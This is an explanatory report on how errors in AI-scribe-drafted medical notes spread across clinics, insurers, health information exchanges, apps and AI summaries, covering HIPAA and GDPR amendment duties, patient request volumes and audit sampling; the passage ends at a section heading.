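When a clinic amends an AI-drafted note, most copies stay wrong. Within days, a false entry can reach another practice, an insurer and the patient's phone, which each keep a separate record. HIPAA and the GDPR require the clinic to pass a correction on, but neither makes anyone responsible for finding every copy.

### How a false allergy spreads

Suppose an American woman sees her family doctor about chest pain. Her answer about allergies is inaudible on the recording, and the scribe's draft lists an aspirin allergy she doesn't have, an error that also appeared in one draft in the Fox audit. The doctor signs the note. Two months later she spots the entry, asks for an amendment and gets it. The table shows where the false entry could have been copied by then.

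| Copy | Who holds it | Does amending the note change it? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed note | The clinic | Yes, though the original text usually stays | The clinic |
| Allergy list | The clinic | Usually not, because it is a separate entry | A clinician, who has to change the list |
| Referral letter | A cardiology practice | No | The clinic has to send the amendment, and the practice has to amend its own record |
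| Later notes with copied text | The clinic and any other provider whose staff copied it | No | Each provider, for its own notes |
| Health information exchange | The exchange, or the providers connected to it | Only for someone who looks up the record again | The clinic, with the exchange's help |
| Claim file | The health insurer | No | The clinic has to send the amendment, and the insurer has to amend its file |
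| Patient's app | The app company, or the patient's own phone | Only if the app downloads the record again | The patient |
| AI summary | Whoever saved it | Not if it is already saved, and a new summary may still repeat the error | The organisation that saved it |

The allergy list is the most urgent copy to correct. The next doctor may not read the note, but prescribing software checks the list whenever someone orders a drug. If aspirin stays on the list, doctors will keep getting warnings, and a scribe that reads the chart may put the allergy into her next note. Under HIPAA, the clinic must amend the list as well as the note.

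Staff at the cardiology practice may copy the allergy from the referral letter into their own system, where it appears under the practice's name with a new date. A third doctor who finds the allergy in both records could reasonably take the second entry as confirmation of the first, although both come from the same inaudible answer.

A health information exchange is a network that lets providers see each other's records. Some exchanges store copies centrally, while others fetch the record from the clinic when a provider asks for it. If the exchange fetches records on request, a hospital that looks up the woman after the amendment gets the amended record, but one that looked her up before it may have saved the old version.

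Sending that hospital a new allergy list without aspirin may not be enough. When staff combine two lists, they have good reason to keep an allergy that appears on only one, since the other provider may not have known about it. The clinic needs to tell the hospital that the aspirin entry was wrong.

The insurer may have the allergy recorded as a code on a claim or in a copy of the note that the clinic sent to justify a payment. This record is less likely to affect her next prescription, but it could mislead someone who relies on her claims history.

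Her phone may hold a copy too. In November 2026, the US government finalised changes to the HIPAA privacy rule that define personal health applications as consumer apps not managed by covered entities or business associates (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). HIPAA's duty to amend doesn't apply to the companies behind these apps. If the app doesn't refresh automatically, she has to download her record again or delete the old copy.

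The new rule will at least make it quicker to get a corrected copy. Providers will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a request for access, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, and providers then have another 180 days to comply. Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that Paula Stannard, who heads the office that enforces HIPAA, is "convinced" the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination. She may well be right, but more sharing also means more copies to correct.

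The error can also affect treatment. If the cardiologist prescribed clopidogrel because of the supposed aspirin allergy, correcting every record wouldn't change the prescription. A clinician has to decide whether the woman should now switch, so the notice of the correction should go to the people treating her as well as to the records department.

### How much of a record is copied text

Clinicians often start a note by copying an earlier one, which is called copying forward. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined about 104 million notes on nearly 2 million patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Almost half of the duplicated text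 came from a different author, so a doctor who corrects only their own notes could miss many copies.

An earlier study, *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017), separated copied text from text that the system imports from elsewhere in the record. It analysed 23,630 hospital notes by 460 clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco. Clinicians had typed only 18% of the text by hand and copied 46%, and the system had imported the other 36%. This matters for the aspirin allergy because the system can import a wrong entry on the allergy list into every new note, even if nobody copies anything.

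Most repeated text is presumably correct, and repetition can be useful when a patient's history hasn't changed. But copying sometimes contributes to harm. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 190 diagnostic errors. Clinicians had copied earlier notes into the visit note in about 7% of the cases, and the reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error in roughly a third of those.

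All three studies predate the widespread use of AI scribes, which could raise or lower these figures. Doctors have less reason to reuse an earlier note if the scribe works only from the conversation, but a scribe that also draws on the chart can repeat old entries in new words, which makes the copies harder to find. For example, a search for "allergic to aspirin" would miss a later note that says the patient "cannot take antiplatelet therapy with ASA" (aspirin).

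### When an AI summary reads the old note

Hospitals also use language models to summarise long records. Because record-keepers usually leave the wrong text in place, the model may receive both the false allergy and the addendum that corrects it. A careful reader would follow the addendum, but a model might list the allergy because it appears in five copied notes and is corrected in only one addendum.

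Language models often treat false details in their input as true. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up test, sign or disease. The models repeated or elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model. Instructing the models to rely on clinically validated information lowered the average from 66% to 44%.

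These models are now well behind the best available, and the team tested answers to questions about short cases rather than summaries of full records. A well-informed model could also have identified the made-up details as nonexistent. An aspirin allergy is plausible, and only the correction shows that it is a mistake, so a better model might not flag it.

The test of interpreted consultations described earlier supports the same conclusion, since both scribes carried more than half of the interpreter's errors into their notes. Neither experiment measured how often a summary ignores a correction. Researchers could measure this by adding a false allergy and a later addendum correcting it to a set of records, varying how far apart the two appear, and counting how often each reaches the summary.

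Until someone has tested a hospital's summary tool in this way, the safest correction appears right next to the error and also changes the allergy list. Staff should check any summary they have already saved, because the next summary may use it as a source.

### What HIPAA requires the clinic to do

When a clinic accepts a request, section 164.526(c)(3) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to make reasonable efforts to send the amendment to two groups within a reasonable time. The first is anyone the patient identifies as having received the information and needing the amendment. The second is anyone the clinic knows has the information and who may have relied on it, or could foreseeably rely on it, to the patient's detriment.

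The cardiologist qualifies for notice of the amendment even if the woman forgets to mention the referral, because the clinic sent the letter and a false aspirin allergy could affect treatment for chest pain. The clinic still needs her agreement before it sends the notice. If she doesn't reply to its request, the amendment may appear only in her own chart.

Contractors can qualify too. HHS's example, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, is a business associate that uses health information to make decisions about individuals. The clinic should notify a scribe vendor that keeps earlier notes and uses them to draft new ones, because that vendor could easily repeat the allergy, but a vendor that deletes everything after the doctor signs has nothing left to correct.

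Under section 164.504(e), a clinic's contract with a vendor that is its business associate must also require the vendor to provide information for amendment and incorporate any amendments. The vendor's contracts with its subcontractors must contain the same terms. A cloud company that stores drafts for the vendor therefore has the same duty, but somebody still has to tell each company what to change.

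When one covered entity, such as a provider or insurer, informs another of an amendment, section 164.526(e) requires the recipient to amend its own records too. The section sets no deadline and gives the recipient no grounds for refusing.

It therefore helps to ask the original clinic to send the notice. The cardiology practice can refuse a request that comes directly from the woman, because another provider created the information, but it has to act if the clinic informs it of the amendment. To check that the correction was made, a patient can ask for a copy of what the clinic sent and then look at the other record.

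### Where the HIPAA duties run out

The clinic has to notify people it knows about, but the rule doesn't require it to search for others. A hospital that found the allergy through an exchange may therefore never hear of the amendment. In guidance from 2008, HHS said that an exchange that tracks where information has gone can help the clinic send the amendment to the right places, but it did not say that exchanges must do this.

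The woman can't easily find the recipients herself either. HIPAA entitles patients to a list of many disclosures from the previous six years, but the list can omit those made for treatment, payment or healthcare operations. That leaves out disclosures to the cardiologist and the insurer, and most of those made through an exchange. Congress voted in 2009 to include such disclosures when they go through an electronic record, but the regulation still exempts them.

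The duty to pass on an amendment also seems to stop after one step. A covered entity that receives a notice must amend its own records, but section 164.526(e) doesn't require it to notify the people it sent the information to. If the cardiologist has already written to a surgeon, the clinic will notify the surgeon only if the woman names the surgeon or the clinic knows about the letter. It would be good practice for the cardiologist to pass the correction on, and many cardiologists probably would if it concerned an allergy.

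Informal corrections may not trigger the notification duties, which apply when a clinic accepts a patient's request for an amendment. If the doctor notices the allergy error first and writes an addendum, the clinic can argue that it doesn't have to notify anybody because the patient didn't request the change. The clinic can make a weaker version of this argument when a patient reports the error in a casual message. An informal message is fine for an error that has stayed in one note. If the error may have been copied elsewhere, the patient should make a formal request, even if the doctor has already agreed to write an addendum.

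HIPAA doesn't cover some recipients. A life insurer may have the woman's records because she authorised their release when she applied for a policy. If she names the insurer, the clinic must make reasonable efforts to inform it, but HIPAA doesn't require the insurer to change its file. State insurance law may give her a separate right to ask the insurer for a correction.

When a provider refuses an amendment, the patient's statement of disagreement is even harder to pass on with an insurance claim. Providers send claims in standard electronic formats, which may have no room for the statement. In that case, the rule allows the provider to send it separately, so whoever processes the claim may see the disputed information without it.

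A request for the aspirin allergy could deal with several of these gaps by listing the places to correct:

"Please amend the note of 3 May and remove aspirin from my active allergy list. Mark the old entry as an error, correct any later notes that repeat it, and send the amendment to my cardiologist, my health plan and the health information exchange. I agree to you contacting them and anyone else you know to have this information. Please tell me when you have done this."

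HIPAA doesn't require the clinic to confirm each notice, but a clinic that has sent them should have no trouble saying so.

### Telling recipients under the GDPR

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell each recipient of the data about a correction, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. The patient doesn't have to name anyone, and the controller doesn't have to consider whether the recipient might rely on the error. If the woman were a patient in Dublin, her clinic would have to tell the cardiologist and any insurer or other organisation to which it had sent the allergy record.

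Article 19 also gives her the right to ask the clinic who the recipients were. In a January 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, which concerned a related right, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person who asks who has received their data is entitled to the actual identities, not just categories such as "business customers". The organisation can give only categories if it can't identify the recipients or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Asking the clinic is a much better way to trace a false allergy than using HIPAA's list of disclosures.

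The Article 19 exceptions for impossibility and disproportionate effort are open to interpretation. A clinic would struggle to show that contacting three known doctors about an allergy error was disproportionate. It would have a better case if a faulty scribe had put the wrong time of day in 10,000 letters. The effort has to be weighed against something, so the seriousness of the error should count. "Impossible" may cover a recipient the clinic can't identify, but the clinic would have a weak case if it had kept no record of where it sent its letters.

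Article 19 doesn't specify what the recipient must do next, but a hospital or insurer that decides how to use its copy is itself a controller and must keep that copy accurate. A recipient that corrects its copy should also consider where it has sent the data, although it is less clear how Article 19 applies when the correction began with a notice rather than a patient's request.

If a scribe vendor acts as a processor, its contract must require it under Article 28 to help the clinic, as controller, answer patients' requests, as far as possible and in a way that suits the processing. The clinic decides whether the recorded allergy is wrong and tells the vendor to correct or delete it in any transcript, draft or stored summary. To give useful instructions, the clinic has to know what the vendor keeps, including backups and copies held by other companies.

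### Data a vendor has already used to improve its model

Neither law offers a simple way to correct a model that has learned from the false note. Some vendors may use recordings, drafts and signed notes to improve their products, as the lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital alleges. If the woman's note became a training example, the vendor can correct or remove the stored example, but it can't directly delete the aspirin allergy from the trained model, because training spreads each example's effect across a very large number of parameters.

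If the doctor signed the draft unchanged, the vendor may have treated it as an example of a good note, even though the scribe had filled in an inaudible answer. Enough examples like that could train the model to fill in answers it should leave blank. The risk is greater for other patients than for this woman, because one training example is unlikely to make the model record the allergy for her again.

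The legal position depends partly on whether anyone can still connect the data to the patient. HIPAA doesn't restrict properly de-identified information, and the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Once a vendor has removed everything that identifies the woman, it may have no way to find her note and no duty to correct it. It is harder to say how European law treats the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to assess each case.

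Clinics can reduce the problem by contract, for example by forbidding training on their notes or by delaying it until patients have had time to report errors. They can also tell the vendor about confirmed mistakes, such as a nonexistent allergy recorded when the answer was inaudible, so that the company can try to fix the fault in the next version. These reports don't have to include the patient's name.

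### Sending a correction between record systems

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging health records, could automate some of this work. It records each allergy as a separate entry with a status, such as "confirmed", "refuted" or "entered in error". The aspirin allergy should never have been in the record, so "entered in error" suits it better than "refuted", which suits an allergy that a later test has ruled out.

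Giving the allergy entry a status that marks it as wrong is more useful than deleting it, because the receiving system gets notice of the error and can then find its matching entry and stop using it for warnings. This works only if the system kept the original entry's identifier and its software acts on the new status. If someone at the cardiology practice typed the allergy in by hand, there is no identifier to match, and a person has to make the change.

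FHIR can also carry provenance, a record of who or what created an entry, when, and from which source. The creator can be a device as well as a person, so a provenance record could name both the scribe and the doctor who signed. It could also show that the cardiology practice took the allergy from the clinic's letter. Staff could use this information to search for every entry that came from the faulty note, and auditors could use it to look for wider patterns.

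In practice, records often include much less information about where an entry came from. The US minimum data set for exchanging records has long included the time of an entry and the organisation that wrote it, but these details don't show whether an AI scribe drafted it. Text can also lose its history when it is copied and pasted into a new note. A record system could preserve the source of pasted text, but only if its developer has built in that feature.

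HL7, which maintains FHIR, has published a guide for sending correction requests in the same format. The patient's app sends a message that identifies the entry and explains what is wrong. The provider's system opens a task for staff, and the patient can follow its progress, answer questions and object to a refusal. This would suit the woman with the aspirin allergy, since her app could attach the exact entry and she wouldn't have to describe it. But the messages pass only between the patient and one provider, so they don't carry an accepted amendment on to the cardiologist or the insurer.

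Few patients can count on their app to send a correction request, because connections to American record systems mostly let apps read data but not send anything back. The federal health IT office, ONC, says in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that it wants future certification rules to "move beyond read-only interactions", but it doesn't commit there to including correction requests.

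### What American record software has to do

The US government certifies record software that meets its technical criteria. Certification is voluntary for developers, but federal payment programmes give hospitals and doctors strong reasons to use certified products. One criterion requires the software to let staff select the record a patient wants to amend and attach an accepted amendment or a link to it. If the provider refuses the amendment, staff must be able to attach or link the request and the refusal.

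ONC proposed removing the amendments criterion in December 2025, along with those for audit reports and accounting of disclosures, as its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows. The final rule of October 2026 removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC had originally planned to remove 34. Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that all the privacy and security requirements survive. These include the amendments criterion.

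The case for removing the certification test for amendments was that certification costs developers money and that HIPAA already obliges providers to handle amendments, whatever software they buy. Removing the test wouldn't have changed a patient's rights under HIPAA, and developers would probably have kept a function that their customers need. Still, a common test gives some assurance that a small clinic's software can attach an amendment.

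The criterion doesn't require certified software to find copied text, update the allergy list when a doctor amends a note, or send the amendment to anyone. A clinic could attach the woman's amendment as the criterion requires and still have to contact the cardiologist, the exchange and the insurer.

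## Whether request procedures can cope with the volume

Even large American hospital groups seem to receive only a few hundred formal amendment requests a year. If 5% of signed AI-drafted notes contain an important error, patients will probably ask for corrections to only a small fraction of those notes. But records offices could struggle if many more patients asked.

### How many patients ask

The most detailed count comes from the University of Michigan's health system. Hanauer, Preib and colleagues (2014), in *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests*, analysed the amendment requests it had on file from March 2006 to December 2012. In that time, 181 patients submitted 205 forms, or about 30 a year, in a system with nearly 2 million clinic visits annually. The system received about two amendment forms for every 1,000 requests for a copy of a record.

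The 205 forms contained 818 requests, since one form could ask for several changes. Of these requests, 77.8% were to correct wrong information, 15.6% to add missing information, and 6.6% to remove accurate information. Clinicians approved 49.6% of all requests and refused 47.8%, and the outcome of the rest was unclear. They approved 58.6% of requests to add missing information, but only 27.8% of those to remove accurate information. One approved request changed "fibrocystic breast cancer" to "fibrocystic breast disease", a much less serious condition.

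During the study, patients in Michigan couldn't read their notes online. They had to ask for a copy in writing, often pay for it by the page, and then contact the records department for a separate amendment form. Requests rose in the last three months, soon after the hospital introduced a portal that showed medicines, allergies and conditions.

Later counts are patchy. Since April 2021, a federal rule has required American providers to give patients access to their electronic records. In an online discussion that the AMA hosted about two months later, a clinician described a health system with about a million active patients. It received five to seven change requests a week both before and after it opened its notes to patients.

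Amendment requests have also increased at other organisations. In *Managing Patient Requests for Amendments*, a blog post for a medical records company, Carr reports that Baptist Health South Florida went from seven requests in 2003 to more than 300 a year. Chavis (2014) reported in *Ch-Ch-Ch-Changes* that requests at the University of Wisconsin's hospital rose from one or two a week to between six and ten. None of these counts separates requests about AI-drafted notes from other requests.

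Formal counts also miss many corrections. *Prevalence and Factors Associated with Patient-Requested Corrections to the Medical Record* found that 6.5% of portal users in American surveys from 2017 and 2019 said they had requested a correction through the portal in the past year. Those requests could have been about a wrong phone number as well as a wrong diagnosis. In the AMA discussion, a clinician from Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, which had 4.7 million patients, said it had no formal process for concerns about notes and doctors simply corrected the mistakes. For example, a patient noticed that her note listed a repeat colonoscopy in five years when the doctor had told her three, and the doctor changed it.

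Even less is known about England. Healthwatch England couldn't establish how many people who noticed problems in their records got them corrected. But 20% of them said they had struggled to convince staff about something in their medical history because the record didn't mention it.

### What staff do with each request

In Michigan, the records department identified the disputed document and contacted the clinician responsible for it. The clinician approved the change or gave a reason for refusing, and the department wrote to the patient. This generally took no more than 60 days. Patients could appeal to the health system's privacy director, an option HIPAA doesn't require.

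Baptist's privacy office also asks whether the error affects future care, which other parts of the record need an addendum, and whether the hospital has to send a new bill. If a clinician won't cooperate, the office can take the matter as far as the chief medical officer.

A records manager at the Sharp Rees-Stealy clinics in San Diego told Chavis that a simple request took at least two hours to process. Other requests take far longer. In Wisconsin, a false report that a patient had been riding a motorcycle without a helmet spread to 80 notes by 35 clinicians, and the records staff had to find every note and coordinate the amendments.

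Delay makes it harder for clinicians to review a correction request. One doctor in Michigan refused a request because they could not remember the case from five years earlier. In two refusals, the person who had seen the patient no longer worked in the department.

Some request forms add obstacles. University of Michigan Health-West (2024) can deny a request that lacks a handwritten signature. It also counts the 60-day deadline from when its amendment team receives the form, although HIPAA counts it from when the organisation receives the request. Such requirements may reduce the number of requests without making the notes more accurate.

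### An estimate for a million notes

A simple multiplication gives a rough idea of how many errors patients would report:

Requests = notes × share of drafts with an important error × share of those errors missed at signing × share of notes patients read × share of errors they notice × share they pursue

Most of the input values in the table are assumptions, and even the measured ones come from settings that differ from an ordinary clinic.

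| Input | Value | Measured or assumed? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,000,000 | Assumed | About a year's work for 250 doctors who each see 20 patients a day |
| Drafts with an important error | 0.25 | Measured in staged consultations | Fox and colleagues found 24.8% after excluding errors in names, sex and dates |
| Errors missed at signing | 0.2 | Assumed | Doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in the experiment with patient messages |
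| Notes read by the patient | 0.3 | Assumed | About 20% of patients offered a note opened it at one health system in the AMA discussion |
| Errors noticed | 0.2 | Assumed | Bell and colleagues found that about one in five readers had ever noticed a mistake, which is a different measure |
| Errors pursued | 0.5 | Measured in a Nordic survey | About half the patients who saw errors or omissions took no action, according to *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* |

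With these values, 250,000 drafts have an important error, and 50,000 still have it after the clinician signs. Patients read 15,000 of these faulty notes, notice the error in 3,000 and ask for a correction in 1,500. Patient requests therefore leave at least 48,500 faulty notes uncorrected, and more if the clinic refuses some requests.

The estimate of 1,500 per million visits is probably too high for formal requests. The Michigan system received about 15 forms per million clinic visits, about a hundredth as many. Some of that gap may be because its patients had much poorer access to their notes, but the estimate also counts informal attempts to get an error corrected as well as formal requests. In the Nordic survey, about a quarter of the patients who saw a problem told staff at their next visit, and many of them probably never filled in a form.

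However, the estimate leaves out requests to change correct notes, and staff have to answer those too. The starting error rate is also uncertain. With the Davis study's figure of 5.3% for serious errors, the same calculation gives 10,600 faulty signed notes and about 320 requests.

Doubling any one of the inputs doubles the number of requests the office receives, but the inputs differ in how they affect the errors that remain in the records. The next table varies the share of notes that patients read and the share of errors that clinicians miss.

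| Scenario | Faulty signed notes | Requests | Faulty notes left, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50,000 | 1,500 | 48,500 |
| Patients read 60% of notes | 50,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| Patients read every note | 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Clinicians miss 10% of errors | 25,000 | 750 | 24,250 |
| Clinicians miss two-thirds of errors | 166,667 | 5,000 | 161,667 |

Getting every patient to read every note would remove 3,500 more errors. Halving the share of errors that clinicians miss would leave about 24,000 fewer in the records, and the office would receive half as many requests.

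The table also shows why the number of requests is a poor measure of accuracy. An office would receive 5,000 requests if every patient read their notes or if clinicians missed two-thirds of the errors, but the second case would leave more than three times as many faulty notes as the first.

### Too many requests, or too few

At two hours each, 1,500 requests would take 3,000 hours, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. An organisation with 250 doctors could manage that. But its records would still contain at least 48,500 notes with an important error. Staff might not realise this, even if they were answering every request on time.

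If patients instead read every note, noticed half the errors and reported all of those, the office would receive 25,000 requests, and another 25,000 errors would remain. The office would need about 28 full-time employees, each working 1,800 hours a year, and each clinician would have to consider about 100 requests.

Health organisations can handle large volumes of requests when the task is routine. In 2024, Ontario's health organisations received 117,595 requests for access to health records and answered 97.5% within 30 days, according to the IPC, the province's privacy commissioner. Access usually means finding and copying a file, but a correction often requires a decision from the clinician who wrote the note.

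Preventing the errors may be cheaper than correcting them on request. One extra minute of review per note would take clinicians about 16,700 hours for a million notes. If that halved the number of missed errors, each error avoided would take 40 minutes of review, compared with at least two hours to handle a request. But a doctor's hour costs more than a records clerk's, and nobody knows whether one extra minute would be enough to halve the missed errors.

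### A quick route for plain facts

Many factual errors don't need a full investigation. If the note lists cetirizine and the prescription was for Cetraben, a pharmacist or a trained member of the records staff could check the prescription and correct the note the same day. Disputed diagnoses would still go to the clinician.

The Michigan results offer some support for shorter reviews. Patients made 36 requests about information they had seen in the portal or a printed visit summary, which mostly contained facts such as medicines and test results. Clinicians approved 35 of the requests. A long review adds little when nearly every request succeeds, although 36 requests is a small sample.

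Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, tested a similar approach before AI scribes came into use. It asked patients to check their medication lists before a visit, and 89% of those who completed the form requested changes. Pharmacists phoned the patients and accepted 67% of the changes, Chavis reports.

Patients can be wrong about plain facts too, which is the main objection to a quick route. The pharmacists turned down a third of the changes. In Michigan, one patient asked the hospital to remove a reference to drug use or acknowledge that he didn't use illegal drugs, but the record included a positive test for cocaine and opiates. A quick route would therefore still need someone qualified to check the evidence. If this route cut the average time per request to 20 minutes, which is a guess, the 25,000 requests would take about five employees instead of 28.

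The clinic should still log each correction as an accepted amendment request, so that the duty to pass it on applies.

### Reporting errors through the portal

A quick route saves time on each request but doesn't help patients who never find out how to make one. A link next to the note could help them. OpenNotes describes a small pilot in which patients used such a link to give feedback on their notes. Clinicians confirmed that 64% of the items patients reported were definite or possible safety concerns, and 57% of the cases led to a change in the record or in the patient's care. None of the doctors said their workflow had got worse.

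Later studies at several American hospitals also collected feedback through a link. According to a participant in the AMA discussion, clinicians corrected 60% to 70% of the reported inaccuracies, and only two reports went to formal arbitration. Most reports may therefore not need the full amendment procedure.

The usual objection to an open channel is that it brings in complaints and medical questions as well as corrections, as it did in Sweden. Hagström and colleagues found that one patient left 99 comments. When a patient shared a comment, staff saw only a small symbol in the record. They had no duty to read the comments, so a patient could report a dangerous error and nobody had to act on it.

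A better design would turn each report into a task for a named person. PCC's *Chart Amendment Requests*, a guide to one American record system, describes how staff can assign a request to a physician. When the physician opens the task, the chart scrolls to the request.

Even a good portal will reach some patients more than others. In the American surveys, people who used their portal at least ten times in a year had more than three times the odds of requesting a correction. The review *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records* found that between 0.2% and 22% of registered users changed their core medical data when this was optional.

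Patients may not want to make the changes themselves. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, most focus group participants wanted clinicians, ideally their GP, to have the final say. Some thought GPs were too busy and suggested a central NHS body. That body could correct a wrong date of birth, but it would know even less than the records department about what a doctor said during an appointment.

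### Reading the note before going home

Some doctors already show patients the note at the end of the visit. Good Morning America describes a patient in Pennsylvania whose doctor showed her the AI summary after a 30-minute appointment, including the examination findings and the treatment plan. At that point, the doctor and patient both still remember the conversation, and the recording probably still exists. If the doctor hasn't signed the note yet, it can be corrected without a formal request.

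If patients read the draft before it entered the record, they would not need to open the note later and then contact the clinic. In the estimate, if every patient did this and noticed a fifth of the 50,000 errors that doctors had missed, 10,000 errors would never enter the record. The existing route would correct at most 1,500 of the 50,000.

No published trial seems to have measured how many scribe errors patients catch this way, and a fifth may be too high. One doctor in the AMA discussion told patients at the end of each visit that they could review the note and send corrections, but never heard back. The notes may have been accurate, or patients may have been reluctant to correct their doctor.

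Time is the biggest obstacle. Two minutes of reading in each of 20 appointments adds 40 minutes to the day, more than twice the 16-minute saving associated with scribes in the study of five American institutions. Doctors could limit the check to medicines, allergies, diagnoses and next steps, and read them aloud to patients who can't easily read the screen. This would miss an examination that the scribe invented, but it would cover most of the entries that could affect the next prescription.

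### One correction for a repeated fault

Individual requests are a poor way to correct errors caused by a software fault. Suppose an update causes a scribe to add normal abdominal findings to 10,000 notes of telephone consultations. If patients read their notes, noticed the errors and pursued them at the rates used in the estimate, they would report 300 of them. Staff would spend 600 hours on those requests, and the other 9,700 notes would still describe an examination that never took place.

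Once an audit has identified the affected notes, the clinic could correct them together by adding the same dated addendum to each and sending a standard message to patients and anyone who received the notes. There appears to be no published trial of this for a scribe fault. The Wisconsin staff did something similar on a much smaller scale, with 80 notes, but these all concerned one patient and one false statement.

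A mass correction could make accurate notes wrong. A few of the 10,000 patients may have gone to the clinic later the same day, and the doctor may have added real findings to the telephone note. The addendum should therefore say that the software may have added the findings and that nobody has confirmed them. Clinicians could then check the findings, starting with patients whose treatment depended on them, such as someone with severe stomach pain whom a doctor decided not to send to hospital.

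## Audits that would stop errors from spreading

No rule in the United States, the European Union or England clearly requires a clinic to compare its signed AI-drafted notes with recordings of the consultations. NHS England comes closest by telling organisations that use scribes to run "ongoing audits of clinical documentation", but it lets them decide how many notes to check and what to check them against.

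An audit can find errors in notes that no patient has read and show that many of those errors have the same cause. Seven measures would help, from keeping the scribe's draft to reporting serious errors. The cost estimates below assume an organisation with 250 doctors and a million notes a year.

### Keeping the draft

If a clinic keeps the scribe's unedited draft with the signed note, an auditor can tell whether an error came from the software or from the doctor's editing. The clinic then knows whether to call the vendor or speak to the doctor. Keeping drafts could prevent the same error in other records, though it won't correct the faulty note.

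Drafts cost very little to store, since a million of them at 5 kilobytes each take up about 5 gigabytes. Clinics should keep them outside the ordinary chart so that other staff don't mistake a draft for the finished note.

### Labels and edit logs

Labelling the passages that the scribe drafted could stop a fabrication from seeming more credible as staff copy it, because a doctor who sees an unlikely finding marked as AI-drafted has a reason to repeat the examination. The line that NHS England suggests adding to the end of a letter shows only that a scribe helped write it.

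Labels on AI-written text are easy to add, but readers will soon ignore them if nearly every note has one. It's also unclear how to label a sentence the doctor has half rewritten. A hidden mark that software can read may be more useful, because it could stay attached when staff copy the text, and auditors could search for it.

A log of edits and review times shows when the doctor opened the draft, what they changed and when they signed. It could expose errors missed because nobody read the note. Someone reading 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds for a 400-word draft, so a doctor who signs it after ten seconds can't have read it all. A long review time proves less, since the doctor may have left the draft open while doing something else.

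American record systems already log many edits. HIPAA's security rule requires audit controls, which record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. The certification criteria for record software also cover "auditable events and tamper-resistance" and audit reports, according to Alabama HIMSS, a chapter of a health IT association. These logs are mainly useful for catching snooping and tampering. They don't have to show how long a doctor spent reading a draft. If the doctor edits the draft in the vendor's app and pastes the result into the chart, the record system may log only the finished text.

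### Checking a random sample

To find out how often signed notes are wrong, a clinic has to pick some at random and have a clinician compare each with its recording. This comparison can catch omissions as well as false statements. The software should choose the visits without telling the doctor, who might otherwise check those notes more carefully. It must also exempt the chosen recordings from automatic deletion.

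Suppose the reviewers find no serious error in 300 notes. If 1% of all notes had one, the chance of drawing 300 clean notes would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. The upper 95% limit on the true rate is therefore about 1%. For any clean sample of a reasonable size, dividing 3 by the number of notes gives roughly this limit. A rate of 1% could still mean 10,000 notes with serious errors in every million.

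A clinic that expects to find errors needs a larger sample to measure the rate precisely. The usual formula is:

Notes needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or about 456 notes. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample to about 1,825 notes.

Both calculations assume that the reviewers find every serious error. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The calculations also assume that the notes are independent. Doctors differ greatly in how much they edit, so 456 notes by ten doctors are weaker evidence about the whole organisation than 456 notes spread across all 250.

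If each note takes 20 minutes to review, auditing a sample of 300 notes every month would take 1,200 hours a year, about two-thirds of a full-time job. At $60 an hour, that comes to $72,000, or about 7 cents for each note the organisation produces. Running the AI checker that tests each fact separately on every draft would cost about $450,000, but it can warn doctors before they sign, which a later audit can't do.

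Monthly samples are better than one large annual sample for catching a sudden fault. Suppose an update puts false findings in 10,000 of one month's 83,000 notes. A sample of 300 from that month would probably include about 36 of them. A sample of 300 from the whole year would include about three, and the clinic might not find them for months.

### Telephone visits, interpreters and accents

A random sample contains few notes from uncommon kinds of visit. The table assumes that one in 10 visits is by telephone and one in 50 involves an interpreter.

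| Visits | Notes in a sample of 300 | Upper 95% limit if none has a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 1% |
| By telephone | 30 | 9.5% |
| With an interpreter | 6 | 39% |

Auditors can learn almost nothing about interpreted visits from a clean result for the whole sample. Telephone visits need their own sample because scribes can record a patient's description as examination findings. Reviewers of interpreted visits must also understand both languages, or they will miss the interpreter's mistakes.

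NHS England also advises organisations to check that a product works for patients with different accents. An average error rate can hide a scribe's problems with some patients' speech. If 20% of notes about patients with a speech impairment have a serious error, compared with 4% of other notes, and these patients make up 5% of visits, the overall rate is 4.8%.

Comparing error rates between groups of patients takes more notes than measuring the rate in one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, a clinic needs about 430 notes from each group. It also has to know which group each patient belongs to. Records often include a patient's first language but rarely their accent, so auditors may have to use language as an imperfect substitute.

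### Publishing the review standard

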